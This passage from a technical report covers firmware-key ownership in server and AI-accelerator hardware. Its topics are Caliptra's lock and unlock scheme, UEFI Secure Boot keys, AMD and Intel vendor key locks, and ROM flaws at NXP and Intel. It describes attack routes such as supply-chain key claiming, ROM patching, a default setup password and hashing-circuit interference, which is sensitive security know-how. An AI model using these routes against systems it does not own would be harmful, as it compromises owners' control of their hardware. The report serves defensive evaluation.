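3. The management controller sends a lock command, which the operator has signed with the LAK's private key. The chip checks the signature, writes a record of both keys to flash memory and burns a fuse during the next restart. It is now Locked.

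Some operators may prefer to stop at step 2. Hillier and Zhang recommend the Volatile state for data centres that can deliver the key again each time power returns and use attestation to confirm it arrived. Locking suits an owner that needs its keys to survive a power cut, or that ships machines to places it doesn't trust.

The Volatile state also lets the operator test a CAK before locking the chip. If the operator has installed the wrong one, it can cut the power and start again. The operator should lock the chip only after its own firmware has started successfully.

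To unlock a chip, the owner asks for a challenge, signs it with the LAK's private key and sends back the signature. The chip then returns to the Volatile state, and the next loss of power erases the remaining keys. The specification lets the owner choose the type of challenge when it locks the chip: a random number, the device's identifier or a fixed value. A random number requires a new signature for every unlock. With a fixed value, one signature can unlock a whole fleet, but anyone who obtains that signature can use it too.

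The two keys can belong to different parties. Hillier and Zhang suggest that a cloud provider could let a tenant hold the CAK's key pair and keep the LAK's itself, so that the provider can reclaim the machine later. In that case, they want the vendor to sign the firmware that handles ownership commands as well. Otherwise, the tenant could use its signature alone to replace the firmware that lets the provider reclaim the machine.

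Caliptra has an optional feature that weakens the separation between the keys. According to CHIPS Alliance's *MCU Firmware Format*, an owner can attach a header to its firmware with up to eight ownership commands, including lock, unlock and rotate, which changes the CAK. The owner can then update a thousand adapters with a single signed file, without a separate challenge for each. But the firmware's signature also authorises the commands, so a thief who can get firmware past the chip's signature checks could unlock the chip without the LAK's private key. The company that builds Caliptra into its chip decides whether to include the feature.

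The Disabled state is for owners who don't want to sign firmware but want to stop anyone else from claiming the chip. Hillier and Zhang specify that the chip still checks the firmware with the vendor's keys in this state, but CHIPS Alliance's technical page, also titled *Device Ownership Transfer*, says the chip boots "without code authentication enforcement". Taken literally, this would let a disabled chip run anything. The phrase probably refers only to the owner's signature, because Caliptra's main specification always requires the vendor's signature on Caliptra's firmware. A buyer who plans to use the Disabled state should still ask the vendor which description is correct. Hillier and Zhang advise against using the state unless the vendor signs all the device's firmware and configuration.

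### How the fuse count protects the owner's record

The record of the owner's keys is stored in ordinary flash memory, which an attacker may be able to rewrite. The chip must therefore check that the record is genuine and current.

Caliptra binds an owner's key to a chip using a secret root key, R, unique to the chip, and a count, n, of the fuses burned so far in a row reserved for ownership. Locking or disabling the chip burns one fuse, and unlocking it burns another, so the chip is Uninitialized or Volatile when the count is even and Locked or Disabled when it is odd.

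The chip combines the root key and the count in a key derivation function (KDF), which computes a new key from a secret and some other input:

K(n) = KDF(R, n)

The same inputs always produce the same effective key, K(n), but a change to either input produces an unrelated one. The chip then uses the effective key to compute a seal over the record:

seal = HMAC(K(n), record)

HMAC is a keyed hash, like the one that seals OpenTitan's owner block, but in Caliptra the key also depends on the fuse count. While the count is even, the chip prepares the key for the next count so it can seal a record before it burns the fuse.

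The following example shows one chip passing from operator A to operator B:

| Event | Fuse count | What the chip does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chip arrives without an owner | 0 | Prepares K(1) for the next record |
| A locks the chip | 0 to 1 | Seals A's record with K(1), then burns a fuse |
| The chip starts under A's ownership | 1 | Computes K(1), finds that the seal matches and loads A's keys |
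| A unlocks the chip | 1 to 2 | Burns a fuse and discards A's record |
| B locks the chip | 2 to 3 | Seals B's record with K(3), then burns a fuse |

Suppose A kept a copy of its old record and writes it back to the flash after the sale. While the count is 2, the chip is unlocked and doesn't take its owner from a stored record. Once the count is 3, the chip checks the record with K(3), and the check fails because A's record was sealed with K(1). A cannot compute a new seal without R, and nobody can return the count to 1. As in OpenTitan, the record would also fail on any other chip.

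A could still use a bad record to stop B's adapter from starting normally, but not to take it over. If the chip finds a bad record when the count is odd, it starts in a recovery mode and accepts only recovery commands. B can fix this with a backup of its own record, since the backup's seal still matches the current count.

This protection lasts only as long as R stays secret, because anyone who knew R could compute the effective key for any count and forge a record with keys of their choice. In versions 2.0 and 2.1, CHIPS Alliance leaves the method of creating R to the company that builds Caliptra into its chip, so a buyer should ask whether R has ever existed outside the chip.

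That company also decides which code burns the fuses. If the boot ROM does it, nobody can change the rules later, even to correct a mistake. If updatable firmware does it, the company can issue corrections, but the owner depends on every future version to apply the rules faithfully. Under Caliptra's signing rule, the owner can at least refuse a new version.

### When the power fails during a change

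The chip cannot write to flash and burn a fuse at the same instant, so a power failure between the two can leave the record and the count out of step. CHIPS Alliance explains what happens when the chip carries out commands from a firmware header:

- During a lock, the chip writes the new record first and then burns the fuse. If the power fails in between, the count is still even, and the chip tries again at the next start.
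- During an unlock, the chip also writes to the flash first, but what it writes will match only the next count. If the power fails before the fuse burns, the chip starts in recovery mode. A backup of the old record can repair it, because the count has not changed.
- During a rotation, the chip burns two fuses, which keeps the count odd, and then seals the updated record. If the power fails after a fuse has burned, neither the record in the flash nor a backup of it will match.

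CHIPS Alliance suggests keeping backups of both the current record and the next one in case a rotation is interrupted. An owner without a usable backup may need the vendor override, which removes the owner's keys from the chip.

### How many transfers the fuses allow

Each cycle of locking and unlocking the chip uses two fuses. CHIPS Alliance recommends at least 64 fuses, enough for 32 cycles, and its reference design has 256, enough for 128. When the fuses run out, an owner can still use the Volatile state but can no longer lock the chip.

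An example on CHIPS Alliance's technical page lists 256 state changes and about 128 cycles for 128 fuses. This contradicts the page's own rule that each change uses one fuse, which limits 128 fuses to 128 changes, or 64 cycles. The example's totals would be correct for 256 fuses.

Even 32 cycles is well above the minimum of eight transfers in the Open Compute Project's checklist for main-processor firmware. However, an owner can use up fuses without selling the chip. Suppose an owner locks a chip that has 64 fuses, rotates its CAK every three months through the firmware header and unlocks the chip for sale after 31 rotations, or just under eight years. It will have used one fuse to lock the chip, 62 to rotate the key and one to unlock the chip, so the buyer will get a working chip that it can never lock.

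A second-hand buyer should therefore ask how many fuses are left. The specification's information command reports the ownership state and hashes of the owner's keys, but vendors choose whether to add details such as the fuse count.

### Who gets to install the first key

An Uninitialized chip accepts its first keys from anyone. Hillier and Zhang chose this design, called trust on first use, so that operators of large fleets wouldn't have to approve each new owner. The current owner authorises only the chip's return to the Uninitialized state, after which anyone can claim it. This makes resale easy because the old and new owners don't need to exchange keys.

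The same freedom lets an interceptor in the supply chain claim new adapters before the buyer does. Hillier and Zhang consider two versions of this attack. In one, the interceptor locks the adapters with its own keys. The adapters then reject the buyer's firmware, and the buyer cannot release them without the interceptor's LAK private key. In the other, the interceptor also installs firmware it has signed, hoping to keep control after the adapters go into service.

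The danger of that firmware depends on who must sign it. If only the owner must sign, the interceptor can run any code. Caliptra requires both the vendor and the owner to sign its firmware, so the interceptor can only run versions the vendor has signed, which could include an old one with a known flaw. The same requirement prevents the buyer from running its own version of this firmware.

An operator that relies on the Volatile state faces the same risk whenever the power returns. Malicious software on the server could send its own CAK before the operator's arrives, and the chip would refuse the operator's CAK until the next power cut. The software could also lock the chip, so that cutting the power would no longer help. A chip the operator has already locked is safer, because any change of ownership needs the operator's authorisation.

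Hillier and Zhang rely on attestation to detect a wrongful claim. Caliptra's boot ROM puts a hash of the owner's public keys for checking firmware into a certificate before changeable firmware runs, so malicious firmware cannot substitute a different hash. The data centre can compare this hash with the hash of its own keys and refuse to connect an adapter that somebody else has claimed.

The data centre should also check the LAK, which Caliptra's specification does not list among the values in this certificate. A chip with the data centre's CAK and a stranger's LAK would run the right firmware, but the stranger could later release the chip. Hillier and Zhang recommend that vendors include both keys in their attestation data.

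Attestation can show that the wrong party owns the chip, but it cannot remove that owner. If the chip is in the Volatile state, the buyer can cut the power and install its own keys. If the interceptor has locked the chip, the buyer has to ask the vendor to use its override. So the buyer may need the vendor's help if someone else takes ownership first, even though it doesn't need the vendor's permission to take ownership itself.

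A server manufacturer can reduce this risk by locking the adapters with its own keys before shipping them, which Hillier and Zhang suggest for dangerous destinations. This prevents an interceptor from claiming the adapters in transit. However, the data centre cannot claim them until the manufacturer signs an unlock command, so the two companies still have to coordinate the handover.

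## Which keys a buyer can replace in servers and AI accelerators

An AI server contains a main processor, several accelerators (the chips that do most of the AI computation), network cards, a management controller and often a separate security chip. Each checks its firmware against a key. In servers on sale in late 2026, a buyer can usually replace the keys that determine which operating system can start, but rarely the key that the hardware uses for its first check.

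### The keys that decide which operating system starts

In most servers the main processor runs UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface) firmware, which prepares the machine and then starts the operating system. Its own form of secure boot, UEFI Secure Boot, checks the signature on each program the firmware loads, including the operating system's bootloader and the option ROMs (small drivers stored on add-in cards).

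In Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025), the company describes two levels of keys and the two lists that they control:

| Key or list | What it does | Who usually controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform key (PK) | Authorises changes to the key-exchange keys | The server maker |
| Key-exchange keys (KEK) | Authorise changes to both lists | Microsoft and the server maker |
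| Allowed list (DB) | Identifies the software that may run | Microsoft and the server maker |
| Forbidden list (DBX) | Identifies software that may not run, even with a valid signature | Microsoft |

Anyone who holds the private half of a key-exchange key can change both the allowed and forbidden lists. Microsoft holds one, so it can allow or ban software on servers it neither made nor owns. This usually helps the owner, because Microsoft can forbid a signed bootloader with a known flaw before attackers make much use of it. But Microsoft could also ban a bootloader that the owner wants to keep. A change takes effect only once it reaches the server's firmware, normally through an operating system update, so an owner who controls updates can hold it back.

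An owner can also take over the whole hierarchy:

1. The owner generates a platform key, a key-exchange key and a key for signing bootloaders.
2. In the firmware's setup menu, the owner clears the existing keys. This puts the firmware into setup mode, in which it accepts new keys without a signature from the old ones. The manual for a server board from ASRock Rack, which ManualsHive hosts, lists a menu entry for this and another for restoring the factory keys.
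3. The owner installs the two lists and the key-exchange key. The platform key goes in last, because installing it ends setup mode.
4. The owner signs its bootloader and restarts the server with Secure Boot on.

Setup mode works by trust on first use, so anyone who can open the menu can take control of the keys. The menu's password is therefore part of the protection, as Nvidia points out for its BlueField network cards, which run their own UEFI firmware. In an older version of the software, a configuration file sets this password to "bluefield", and anyone who opens the menu can turn off Secure Boot by deleting the platform key.

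If an owner removes Microsoft's certificates from the allowed list, some add-in cards may stop working at start-up because Microsoft signed their option ROMs. The ASRock Rack menu lets the owner avoid this by adding the hash of a single file to the allowed list. Microsoft has also split its old certificate for third-party software in two, so an owner can now accept Microsoft's signature on option ROMs without accepting every third-party bootloader it has signed.

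### When Microsoft's certificates expired

Every Windows machine with Secure Boot originally carried the same set of Microsoft certificates, issued in 2011. They all expired in 2026:

| 2011 certificate | What it signs | Expired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key-exchange key | Changes to the allowed and forbidden lists | June 24 |
| Third-party certificate | Other companies' bootloaders and option ROMs | June 27 |
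| Windows certificate | The Windows bootloader | October 19 |

Servers without the 2023 replacement certificates still start and install ordinary Windows updates. But according to Microsoft, they can no longer receive updates to the Windows bootloader or the two lists, or fixes for newly discovered flaws in the early boot process.

Microsoft installs the 2023 Secure Boot certificates automatically on most Windows devices, but not on servers. Microsoft's *Prepare your servers for Secure Boot certificate updates* (2026) tells administrators to start the update by hand on any Windows Server machine that has Secure Boot on and lacks these certificates.

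A buyer who has not changed the factory keys needs Microsoft to issue the new key-exchange key and the holder of the platform key, normally the server maker, to authorise it. If the maker has closed or no longer supports the model, the buyer may have to install the certificate through the setup menu, one server at a time.

An owner with its own platform key can authorise the change itself. If it also signs its own Linux bootloader, the expiry hardly matters. However, unless it keeps a Microsoft key-exchange key, its servers won't accept Microsoft's changes to the forbidden list, and it has to maintain the list itself. An owner that runs Windows still needs Microsoft's new certificate on its allowed list.

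### The server maker's key under the owner's keys

The UEFI firmware enforces the owner's lists, so anyone who can replace that firmware can make it ignore them. To prevent this, some processors check the UEFI firmware against the server maker's key before running it. Replacing the platform key does not affect this check.

AMD's version is Platform Secure Boot. AMD's *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* explains that every EPYC server processor contains an AMD Secure Processor, a dedicated security subsystem that acts as the chip's root of trust. The Secure Processor runs AMD's own firmware, and AMD's key comes first in the chain. If the server maker has enabled Platform Secure Boot, the Secure Processor then checks the UEFI firmware against the maker's key. UEFI Secure Boot comes third, using whatever keys the owner has installed.

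In 2018, ServeTheHome, a website that reviews servers, tried an AMD EPYC processor in a Dell server and found afterwards that it wouldn't work in the site's other test machines. AMD explained to the site in 2020 that its processors leave the factory unlocked and work in any maker's motherboard. The first time a processor starts in a board with Platform Secure Boot enabled, fuses in the processor are burned to tie it to that board maker's firmware-signing key. From then on, it works only in boards that use the same key.

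This is imprinting, as in Stajano and Anderson's scheme for wireless devices, but without the "death" that frees a device for its next owner. The processor also imprints on the server maker, regardless of who buys the machine. A company that designs its own servers could presumably have its own key burned into new processors, since they arrive unlocked. An ordinary buyer gets a processor that already carries the server maker's key, and can run its own UEFI firmware only if the server maker signs it.

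All EPYC processors of these generations have the feature, but each server maker decides whether to enable it. Dell and Lenovo do, according to ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs*. The site's reviewers could move processors between Supermicro and Tyan machines. HPE first told the site that it used the feature, then corrected itself. It fuses its root of trust into its own management controller and leaves the processors unlocked.

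The lock makes used processors harder to resell, because one from a scrapped Dell server works only in another compatible Dell board. This is a problem for dealers who break servers up for parts and for anyone who wants to upgrade an old server with a used processor, but the buyer of a complete second-hand server may never notice the lock.

ServeTheHome's readers disagreed about whether this matters. One, who said their company spent millions of dollars a year on servers, wanted the feature. Another argued that most first owners never change a processor anyway. Others saw it as a way to shrink the second-hand market and sell more new hardware. By AMD's account, the processor can move to any board with the same key, so Dell's *Cybersecurity is in our DNA* overstates the restriction when it advertises the feature as a lock between processor and server "to prevent swaps". The better argument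 for the feature is that it protects the first owner by stopping an attacker from replacing the UEFI firmware, though it would do this equally well if the key were the owner's.

Intel's Boot Guard also checks firmware against the server maker's key. An Intel-signed module runs first and makes the comparison, so the chip vendor's key again comes before the server maker's. The server maker burns the hash of its key into the platform controller hub, a separate chip soldered to the motherboard, so Intel processors moved between servers without trouble. ServeTheHome attributed this to Intel's lack of a comparable feature, but a reader corrected the site.

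With the fuses located as they are in this form of Boot Guard, a second-hand buyer can reuse the processor in another compatible motherboard, but the original motherboard stays tied to its maker's firmware. This makes more sense than AMD's arrangement, because the firmware belongs to the motherboard. However, it gives no more control over the firmware to the buyer, who cannot install their own key once a server maker has enabled Boot Guard and burned the fuses.

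### OpenPOWER servers

Machines built around IBM's POWER9 processor can let their owners change even this lower key. IBM helped found OpenPOWER, an industry group, in 2013 to open up its POWER designs. Raptor Computing Systems, a small American manufacturer, sells POWER9 workstations and servers under the name Talos II and markets them as owner-controlled.

A POWER9 machine checks its boot firmware against a hash of three public keys, the hardware keys. The hash is stored in the SEEPROM, a small rewritable memory in the processor module, whereas AMD and Intel use fuses. Hostboot, OpenPOWER's open-source boot firmware, can replace the hash if it finds a transition image in flash memory. The image specifies the new hardware keys and must be signed with the current ones. The current owner can therefore transfer control of the machine to a new owner, much as in Palmer and colleagues' model.

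Whether a buyer can replace the keys on its own depends on who holds the first set. OpenPOWER's development tools sign firmware with "imprint" keys whose private halves are public. A machine with the hash of these keys offers no protection, because anyone can sign firmware for it. But its buyer can also sign a transition to its own keys without anyone's permission. If the server maker has already installed private production keys, the buyer needs the maker's signature. The boards also have a jumper, a physical switch, that turns enforcement off, so an owner who can open the case can still run its own firmware.

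This flexibility also lets an attacker with physical access to the machine use the same jumper or rewrite the same memory. A fuse would resist that better. A buyer who keeps its servers in a locked data centre may well accept that risk, but POWER9 dates from 2017, and no comparable machine has become common among AI servers.

### Network cards

BlueField is Nvidia's line of network cards with their own Arm processors, which run a separate operating system. Their keys are divided in the same way as the main processor's. The boot ROM checks the first firmware against a key hash in the fuses. According to Nvidia's BlueField documentation, secured cards arrive with Nvidia's hash in the fuses and Nvidia-signed firmware installed, and no outsider can intervene in this check.

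Above it, the card runs UEFI Secure Boot, and here the owner has choices. It can replace the platform key, the key-exchange keys and the allowed list, as long as it first switches Secure Boot off from the card's console. In Nvidia's *Arm OS Secure Boot (Configured from UEFI)*, a newer guide to running a custom operating system, the company also describes two methods that keep the factory keys:

- Microsoft signs the owner's bootloader. The owner doesn't need access to the card's console, which helps in a large fleet, but Nvidia lists dependence on Microsoft as the drawback.
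- The owner adds its own certificate to shim, a small Linux bootloader that Microsoft has already signed. Shim then accepts files that the owner has signed.

A data-centre operator can therefore run its own operating system on its BlueField cards, but it cannot choose which Nvidia firmware runs underneath. If it uses the first method, it still needs a third company's signature to start its own software.

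Simpler network cards have no operating system for the owner to choose. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that customers can add their own certificate chains beside Nvidia's on ConnectX-9, a recent card. The added chains affect how the card proves its identity but give the customer no control over its firmware.

### Management controllers and separate security chips

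The baseboard management controller can restart a server, update its firmware and open its console remotely, so whoever controls it also controls much of the rest of the server. HPE builds its root of trust into the controller's silicon, and the controller runs only firmware that HPE has authenticated. In its statement to ServeTheHome, HPE mentions no way for a customer to install its own key.

Large cloud companies often put a separate security chip in front of the management controller. In Google's servers, a Titan chip sits between the memory that holds the boot firmware and the chips that run it, including the main processor and the management controller (Google, 2024). The Titan chip can refuse firmware before the processor reads it, including old versions that Google has withdrawn. Its root of trust uses OpenTitan. Google both designs the chip and runs the servers, so ownership doesn't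 need to pass from a vendor to a buyer.

Microsoft has a similar arrangement. *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) describes a control module for Azure servers that combines a management controller with a root of trust for the whole machine. TechRadar reports in *Who says crime doesn't pay* that the controller is Microsoft's own Hydra.

Owning such a chip could give a buyer a veto over firmware updates, even in a server whose processor is tied to the maker's key. If the security chip passes only UEFI firmware that the buyer has signed, and the processor runs only firmware that the server maker has signed, the firmware needs both signatures, as Caliptra's does.

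Ordinary buyers may eventually be able to choose the security chip. At an Open Compute Project summit in April 2026, engineers from AMD, Google and the firmware company 9elements presented OpenPRoT, open-source firmware for a server's central root of trust. According to CHIPS Alliance (2026), they also introduced a standard connector for plugging a root-of-trust module into a server's control board. If server makers adopt the connector, buyers could replace a module they distrust. Axiado, which makes server control chips, has demonstrated one containing Caliptra alongside AMD's EPYC processors. Neither demonstration shows that buyers can order a server with their own keys in the security chip.

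Nvidia's systems contain external roots of trust, which are security chips separate from the chips they protect. In documentation from March 2026, Nvidia rules out using anyone else's attestation certificates on these security chips. It doesn't say there whether a customer can install a key for approving firmware.

### What the AI chip companies have disclosed

No public document from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google or Microsoft appears to describe a way for ordinary buyers to install their own firmware key in an AI accelerator. Most of these companies describe a root of trust in their chips or servers, but several leave out the details a buyer would most need.

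Only version 2.1 of Caliptra, from October 2025, supports ownership transfer, so a chip that includes Caliptra may not support it. Since a large chip takes years to design, accelerators that shipped in 2026 probably have an earlier version, if they have Caliptra at all. Even in version 2.1, the subsystem that ownership transfer needs is optional. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure infrastructure blog, reports "broad adoption" of Caliptra but doesn't name any products.

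**Nvidia** is one of Caliptra's founders, but the glossary in its attestation documents for the Grace Blackwell generation omits Caliptra. The glossary lists Nvidia's own Platform Security Controller and internal and external roots of trust. In that generation's switch systems, Nvidia traces every attestation identity to its own certificate authority. According to Nvidia's announcement, the newer Vera Rubin systems are in full production and offer hardware-level attestation. Nvidia may have put Caliptra in one of these chips without saying so.

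**AMD** is another founder. Its newest large accelerator, the MI455X, has a silicon root of trust that supports the Security Protocol and Data Model, a standard set of messages for attestation. In its 2026 white paper on the chip, AMD says this prevents the use of untrusted firmware, but it doesn't say whose key determines which firmware is trusted, and it doesn't mention Caliptra or owner keys. In its launch announcement, AMD (2026) promises secure boot and presents the wider MI400 series as suitable for governments that want "long-term operational control", again without mentioning owner keys. A government that takes this phrase to include control of firmware should ask AMD to put that control in the contract.

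It is also unclear how many customers have the MI455X yet. AMD sells it in Helios, a rack of 72 accelerators. NAND Research wrote in an analyst note that Helios is already shipping through server makers such as HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro, at a reported list price of $5 million to $5.5 million. But in its coverage of the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, ServeTheHome wrote that AMD "expects to ship" Helios. The related MI430X, for scientific computing, will not go on sale until 2027, according to TechRadar's *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built*.

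**Google** has been the most explicit about using Caliptra. In a 2024 description of its data centres, it lists Caliptra as the root of trust inside chips "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs", the last being Google's own AI accelerators. But Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy (2025), in *Ironwood*, say only that the TPU of that name, which Google presented in 2025, has an "integrated root-of-trust" with hardware support for secure boot. This could be Caliptra, but they don't say so. Customers who rent TPUs through Google Cloud don't own the chips, so Google has no reason to transfer the root of trust to them.

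In Kelly's presentation, **Microsoft**, also a founder, lists Caliptra among the five building blocks of Azure's secure hardware but doesn't connect it to a particular accelerator. The launch post for Maia 200, Microsoft's latest AI chip, doesn't make clear whether that chip contains Caliptra. Kelly does say that all new Azure servers in 2025 included the Azure Integrated HSM, a separate chip that guards cryptographic keys. Microsoft runs that chip in its own servers, so an ordinary buyer can learn little from it either.

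Whether **Intel's** Gaudi accelerators support owner keys is unconfirmed. Intel belongs to CHIPS Alliance, but membership doesn't show that Gaudi contains Caliptra. An Intel engineer was due to appear on a panel about Caliptra and other open infrastructure in October 2026, according to CHIPS Alliance.

Large customers can probably get more than the public documents offer. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, by Trippel, Munjal and other engineers from Google and Microsoft, describes three ways to prepare a chip that contains Caliptra. A company can design the chip for itself and control the whole process. It can commission the chip from a vendor and certify each chip's identity on arrival. Or a vendor can build the chip for the open market and ship it with the vendor's certificate already in place. Trippel and colleagues consider ownership transfer in all three cases, so the design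 doesn't exclude open-market buyers. But those buyers get whatever the vendor chose to build, while a customer that commissions its own chip can make owner keys a condition of the order.

The table shows which keys a buyer can replace in each part of the server as of late 2026. "Not stated" means the source describes a root of trust or secure boot but not whether a buyer can replace the keys.

| Component | First key checked | Can a buyer replace it? | Source |
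| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMD EPYC processor | AMD's, then the server maker's if Platform Secure Boot is on | No, once the fuses are burned | ServeTheHome |
| Intel server processor | Intel's, then the server maker's if Boot Guard is on | No, once the fuses are burned | Reader's comment on ServeTheHome for the server maker's key |
| POWER9 processor | The hardware keys, whose hash is in rewritable memory | Yes, with a signature from the current keys | OpenPOWER's Hostboot firmware |
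| UEFI Secure Boot, which runs after the processor's own check | The keys on the allowed list | Yes, through the setup menu | Microsoft; ManualsHive |
| BlueField network card | Nvidia's | No, but the UEFI keys above it are replaceable | Nvidia; Nvidia |
| HPE management controller | HPE's | Not stated | ServeTheHome |
| Google's Titan security chip | Google's | Google is both vendor and owner | Google |
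| Nvidia external root of trust | Not stated | Not stated for firmware; no for attestation certificates | Nvidia |
| Nvidia Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin accelerators | Not stated | Not stated | Nvidia; Nvidia |
| AMD MI455X accelerator | Not stated | Not stated | AMD |
| Google Ironwood accelerator | Not stated | Not stated | Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy |
| Microsoft Maia 200 accelerator | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Microsoft |
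| Intel Gaudi accelerators | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | None found |

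## The boot ROM and the silicon beneath it

An owner's key works only because code on the chip enforces it. In Caliptra that code is the boot ROM, and in OpenTitan it is the ROM_EXT, which runs only if the ROM allows it. In both designs the ROM runs before the chip checks any owner's key, so no owner's key can stop it from running. Replacing the ROM requires replacing the chip.

A vendor that wanted secret control over the chips it sells could build that control into the ROM. The ROM could accept firmware signed with a second, undocumented key. It could report the hash of the owner's firmware while running something else, or copy the device secret before later code blocks access to it. The transfer of ownership would still look normal, because the owner's key would be in place, the owner's commands would work and attestation would pass.

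The ROM's permanence also protects the owner. After the chip leaves the factory, the vendor cannot add a second key to the ROM, even under a government order, and neither can a thief who steals the vendor's signing keys. But the vendor cannot fix mistakes in the ROM either, so OpenTitan keeps it as simple as possible. The ROM does minimal set-up, checks the next stage and jumps to it.

### The patching feature that NXP didn't document

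Oxide Computer, which designs servers, considered NXP's LPC55S69 microcontroller as the root of trust for its machines. NXP had documented little of the ROM, so Oxide's engineers reverse-engineered it. *Exploiting Undocumented Hardware Blocks in the LPC55S69* (Abbott, 2021) describes a hardware block they found that replaces chosen instructions in the ROM with new ones. The chip loads these patches at start-up from an area of its flash memory that NXP fills and customers cannot reprogram. NXP used the feature to fix bugs, and several of the patches on Oxide's chips concerned power settings.

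Even a buyer who had read and approved the ROM would therefore not have known exactly what code the chip ran. Nothing in Abbott's account suggests that NXP could change the patches after selling a chip, or that it used them for anything but repairs.

The immediate danger was an attacker who already ran unprivileged code on the chip. NXP had left the block open to all software, so the attacker could alter ROM functions that more trusted software relied on, such as by making the function that checks firmware signatures always report success. A reset clears such changes, so they could not defeat secure boot at the next start. Oxide told NXP about the flaw in December 2020 and published it in April 2021. MITRE's *CVE-2021-31532* (2021) lists the same feature in NXP's i.MX RT500 and RT600 processors.

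Oxide asked NXP to make the ROM's source code public. NXP refused, saying it showed the code only to approved security test laboratories. Less than eight months later, Oxide found another flaw in the same ROM. According to *Another vulnerability in the LPC55S69 ROM* (Abbott, 2022), the code that receives firmware updates processed part of the file before checking its signature, and failed to check a length. If the update mode was on, anyone who could send the chip an update, signed or not, could run their own code and extract the device secret. This could be a repair shop, a courier or a previous owner.

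NXP could correct the flaw only by making new chips. Its bulletin, *MCU ROM SB2 loader Vulnerability* (2022), tells customers to identify corrected parts by the date code on the package. For some batches of the RT600, the date code isn't enough, and customers have to read the ROM revision from the chip itself. The bulletin gives no date for corrected K32 chips. Owners of older chips can turn off the update and recovery modes that use the faulty code, if they can do without them.

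### The flaw in Intel's management engine

Intel's management engine is a small computer inside the chipset. It holds keys, checks the firmware of other components and helps enforce Boot Guard, which ties a server to its maker's firmware. On affected chips, the hardware that keeps other components out of the engine's memory is off when the engine starts, until the ROM turns it on several hundred microseconds later (Intel, 2020). An attacker who controls another component could use that gap to take over the ROM's execution and reach the engine's keys.

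Intel first heard of the flaw, CVE-2019-0090, from a partner and issued an advisory in May 2019, according to SecurityWeek. The security company Positive Technologies found it independently and said it affected most Intel chipsets of the previous five years.

Positive Technologies' *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders* lists the likely attackers as dishonest suppliers, contractors and employees with physical access, thieves with a stolen laptop and, in some cases, remote attackers. Intel instead emphasises what an attacker would first need, such as control of another component's firmware or a machine whose maker had skipped the final step of locking its settings. Positive Technologies' own test machine had been left unlocked in this way. An attacker did not need Intel's signature in either company's account.

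With the stolen keys, an attacker could pass off one computer as another in attestation, and Positive Technologies says the victim could not detect the theft. Intel lists unauthorised start-up firmware as another possible result. Whoever held the machine could exploit the flaw, and Positive Technologies points out that people could use it on their own computers to get round copy protection.

Positive Technologies called the flaw unfixable, and it does remain in the ROM. Intel released firmware updates against it, which on some chips block the other components before the engine restarts. Someone with physical access could reinstall the old firmware unless the hardware prevents it, and four of the eight chip families in Intel's table lack that protection. Newer Intel chips have the memory guard on from the start.

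### Who can write a ROM patch

Intel's affected ROMs had no patching mechanism, so Intel had to work around the flaw in later code. A vendor that wants to correct the ROM itself can store patches in flash, as NXP did, or in fuses. A fuse-based patch typically holds a ROM address and a replacement instruction. A circuit reads the fuses when the chip starts, then supplies the replacement whenever the processor fetches from that address. Fuses take up space on the chip, so they can usually hold only a few small patches.

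A patch in fuses is as permanent as the ROM, but anyone who can program the unused fuses in the row can add another. If the vendor writes its patches in the factory and then locks the row, the owner gets a ROM that can't be changed. If the vendor leaves the row open to repair chips in the field, firmware with access to the fuses can change the ROM's behaviour after the sale. If only the vendor signs that firmware, the vendor regains the power that an unchangeable ROM was supposed to remove.

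A buyer should ask who can program the patch fuses, when the factory locks them, and whether attestation covers them, since a hash of the ROM's original contents would be the same before and after a patch.

### Whether published source code solves the problem

Abbott argues that people would have found NXP's patching feature much earlier if the ROM's source had been public. Caliptra and OpenTitan publish their ROM source, so anyone can search it for a second key or a badly written check. The buyer still has to find out whether the chip contains the published code.

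With ordinary firmware, a buyer can use reproducible builds to check that the vendor's file matches the source. In a reproducible build, everyone who compiles the same source gets the same file, bit for bit, so the buyer can compile the source and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the vendor's file. The buyer can also compile the source of a published ROM, but the copy to compare it with is inside the chip. Unless the buyer cuts the chip open, they have to rely on the chip to output the ROM's contents or their hash.

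OpenTitan goes further by mixing information about the ROM into the chip's keys. The chip starts from a root key that the vendor provides at manufacture and derives another key from it, the CreatorRootKey. In simplified form:

CreatorRootKey = KDF(root key, device information, H(ROM))

KDF is a key derivation function, as in Caliptra, and H(ROM) is a hash of the ROM. The chip's certified identity comes from this key, so if someone later changed one chip's ROM, that chip's identity would no longer match its certificate.

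This check cannot catch a vendor that put a different ROM in the chip to begin with. Suppose the vendor publishes ROM P but manufactures chips with ROM Q, which accepts a second key. The vendor could let each chip derive its identity from H(Q) and certify the result. The buyer cannot tell that the identity came from Q because they don't know the root key. Or the vendor could wire the hashing circuit to output H(P) whatever the ROM contains. The chip would then produce the same keys, certificates and reports as a chip with ROM P.

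Self-tests have the same weakness. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, warns that a chip could contain extra circuitry that gives the right answers during a test. Evidence about the vendor's honesty therefore has to come from outside the chip. For cases where nobody trusts the designer, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates checking that the chip matches its design from checking that the design has no backdoor.

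### What an outside audit covers

An audit can help with the design. In August and September 2023, Microsoft had the security company NCC Group examine Caliptra's ROM and firmware. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on testing, according to *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023).

One high-risk flaw was found in the ROM code that verifies firmware. By interfering with a hashing circuit it shares with Caliptra, the rest of the chip could get Caliptra to verify a clean firmware file and then run a malicious one. The company that builds Caliptra into its chip would have been well placed to do this, as would anyone who had taken over the chip's other firmware. The flaw could have let a vendor run firmware that the owner had never approved, despite Caliptra's two-signature rule.

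Caliptra's developers had fixed all the reported flaws by October 13, 2023, four months before version 1.0. The ROM was still a file they could edit, whereas NXP had to correct its ROM in new silicon.

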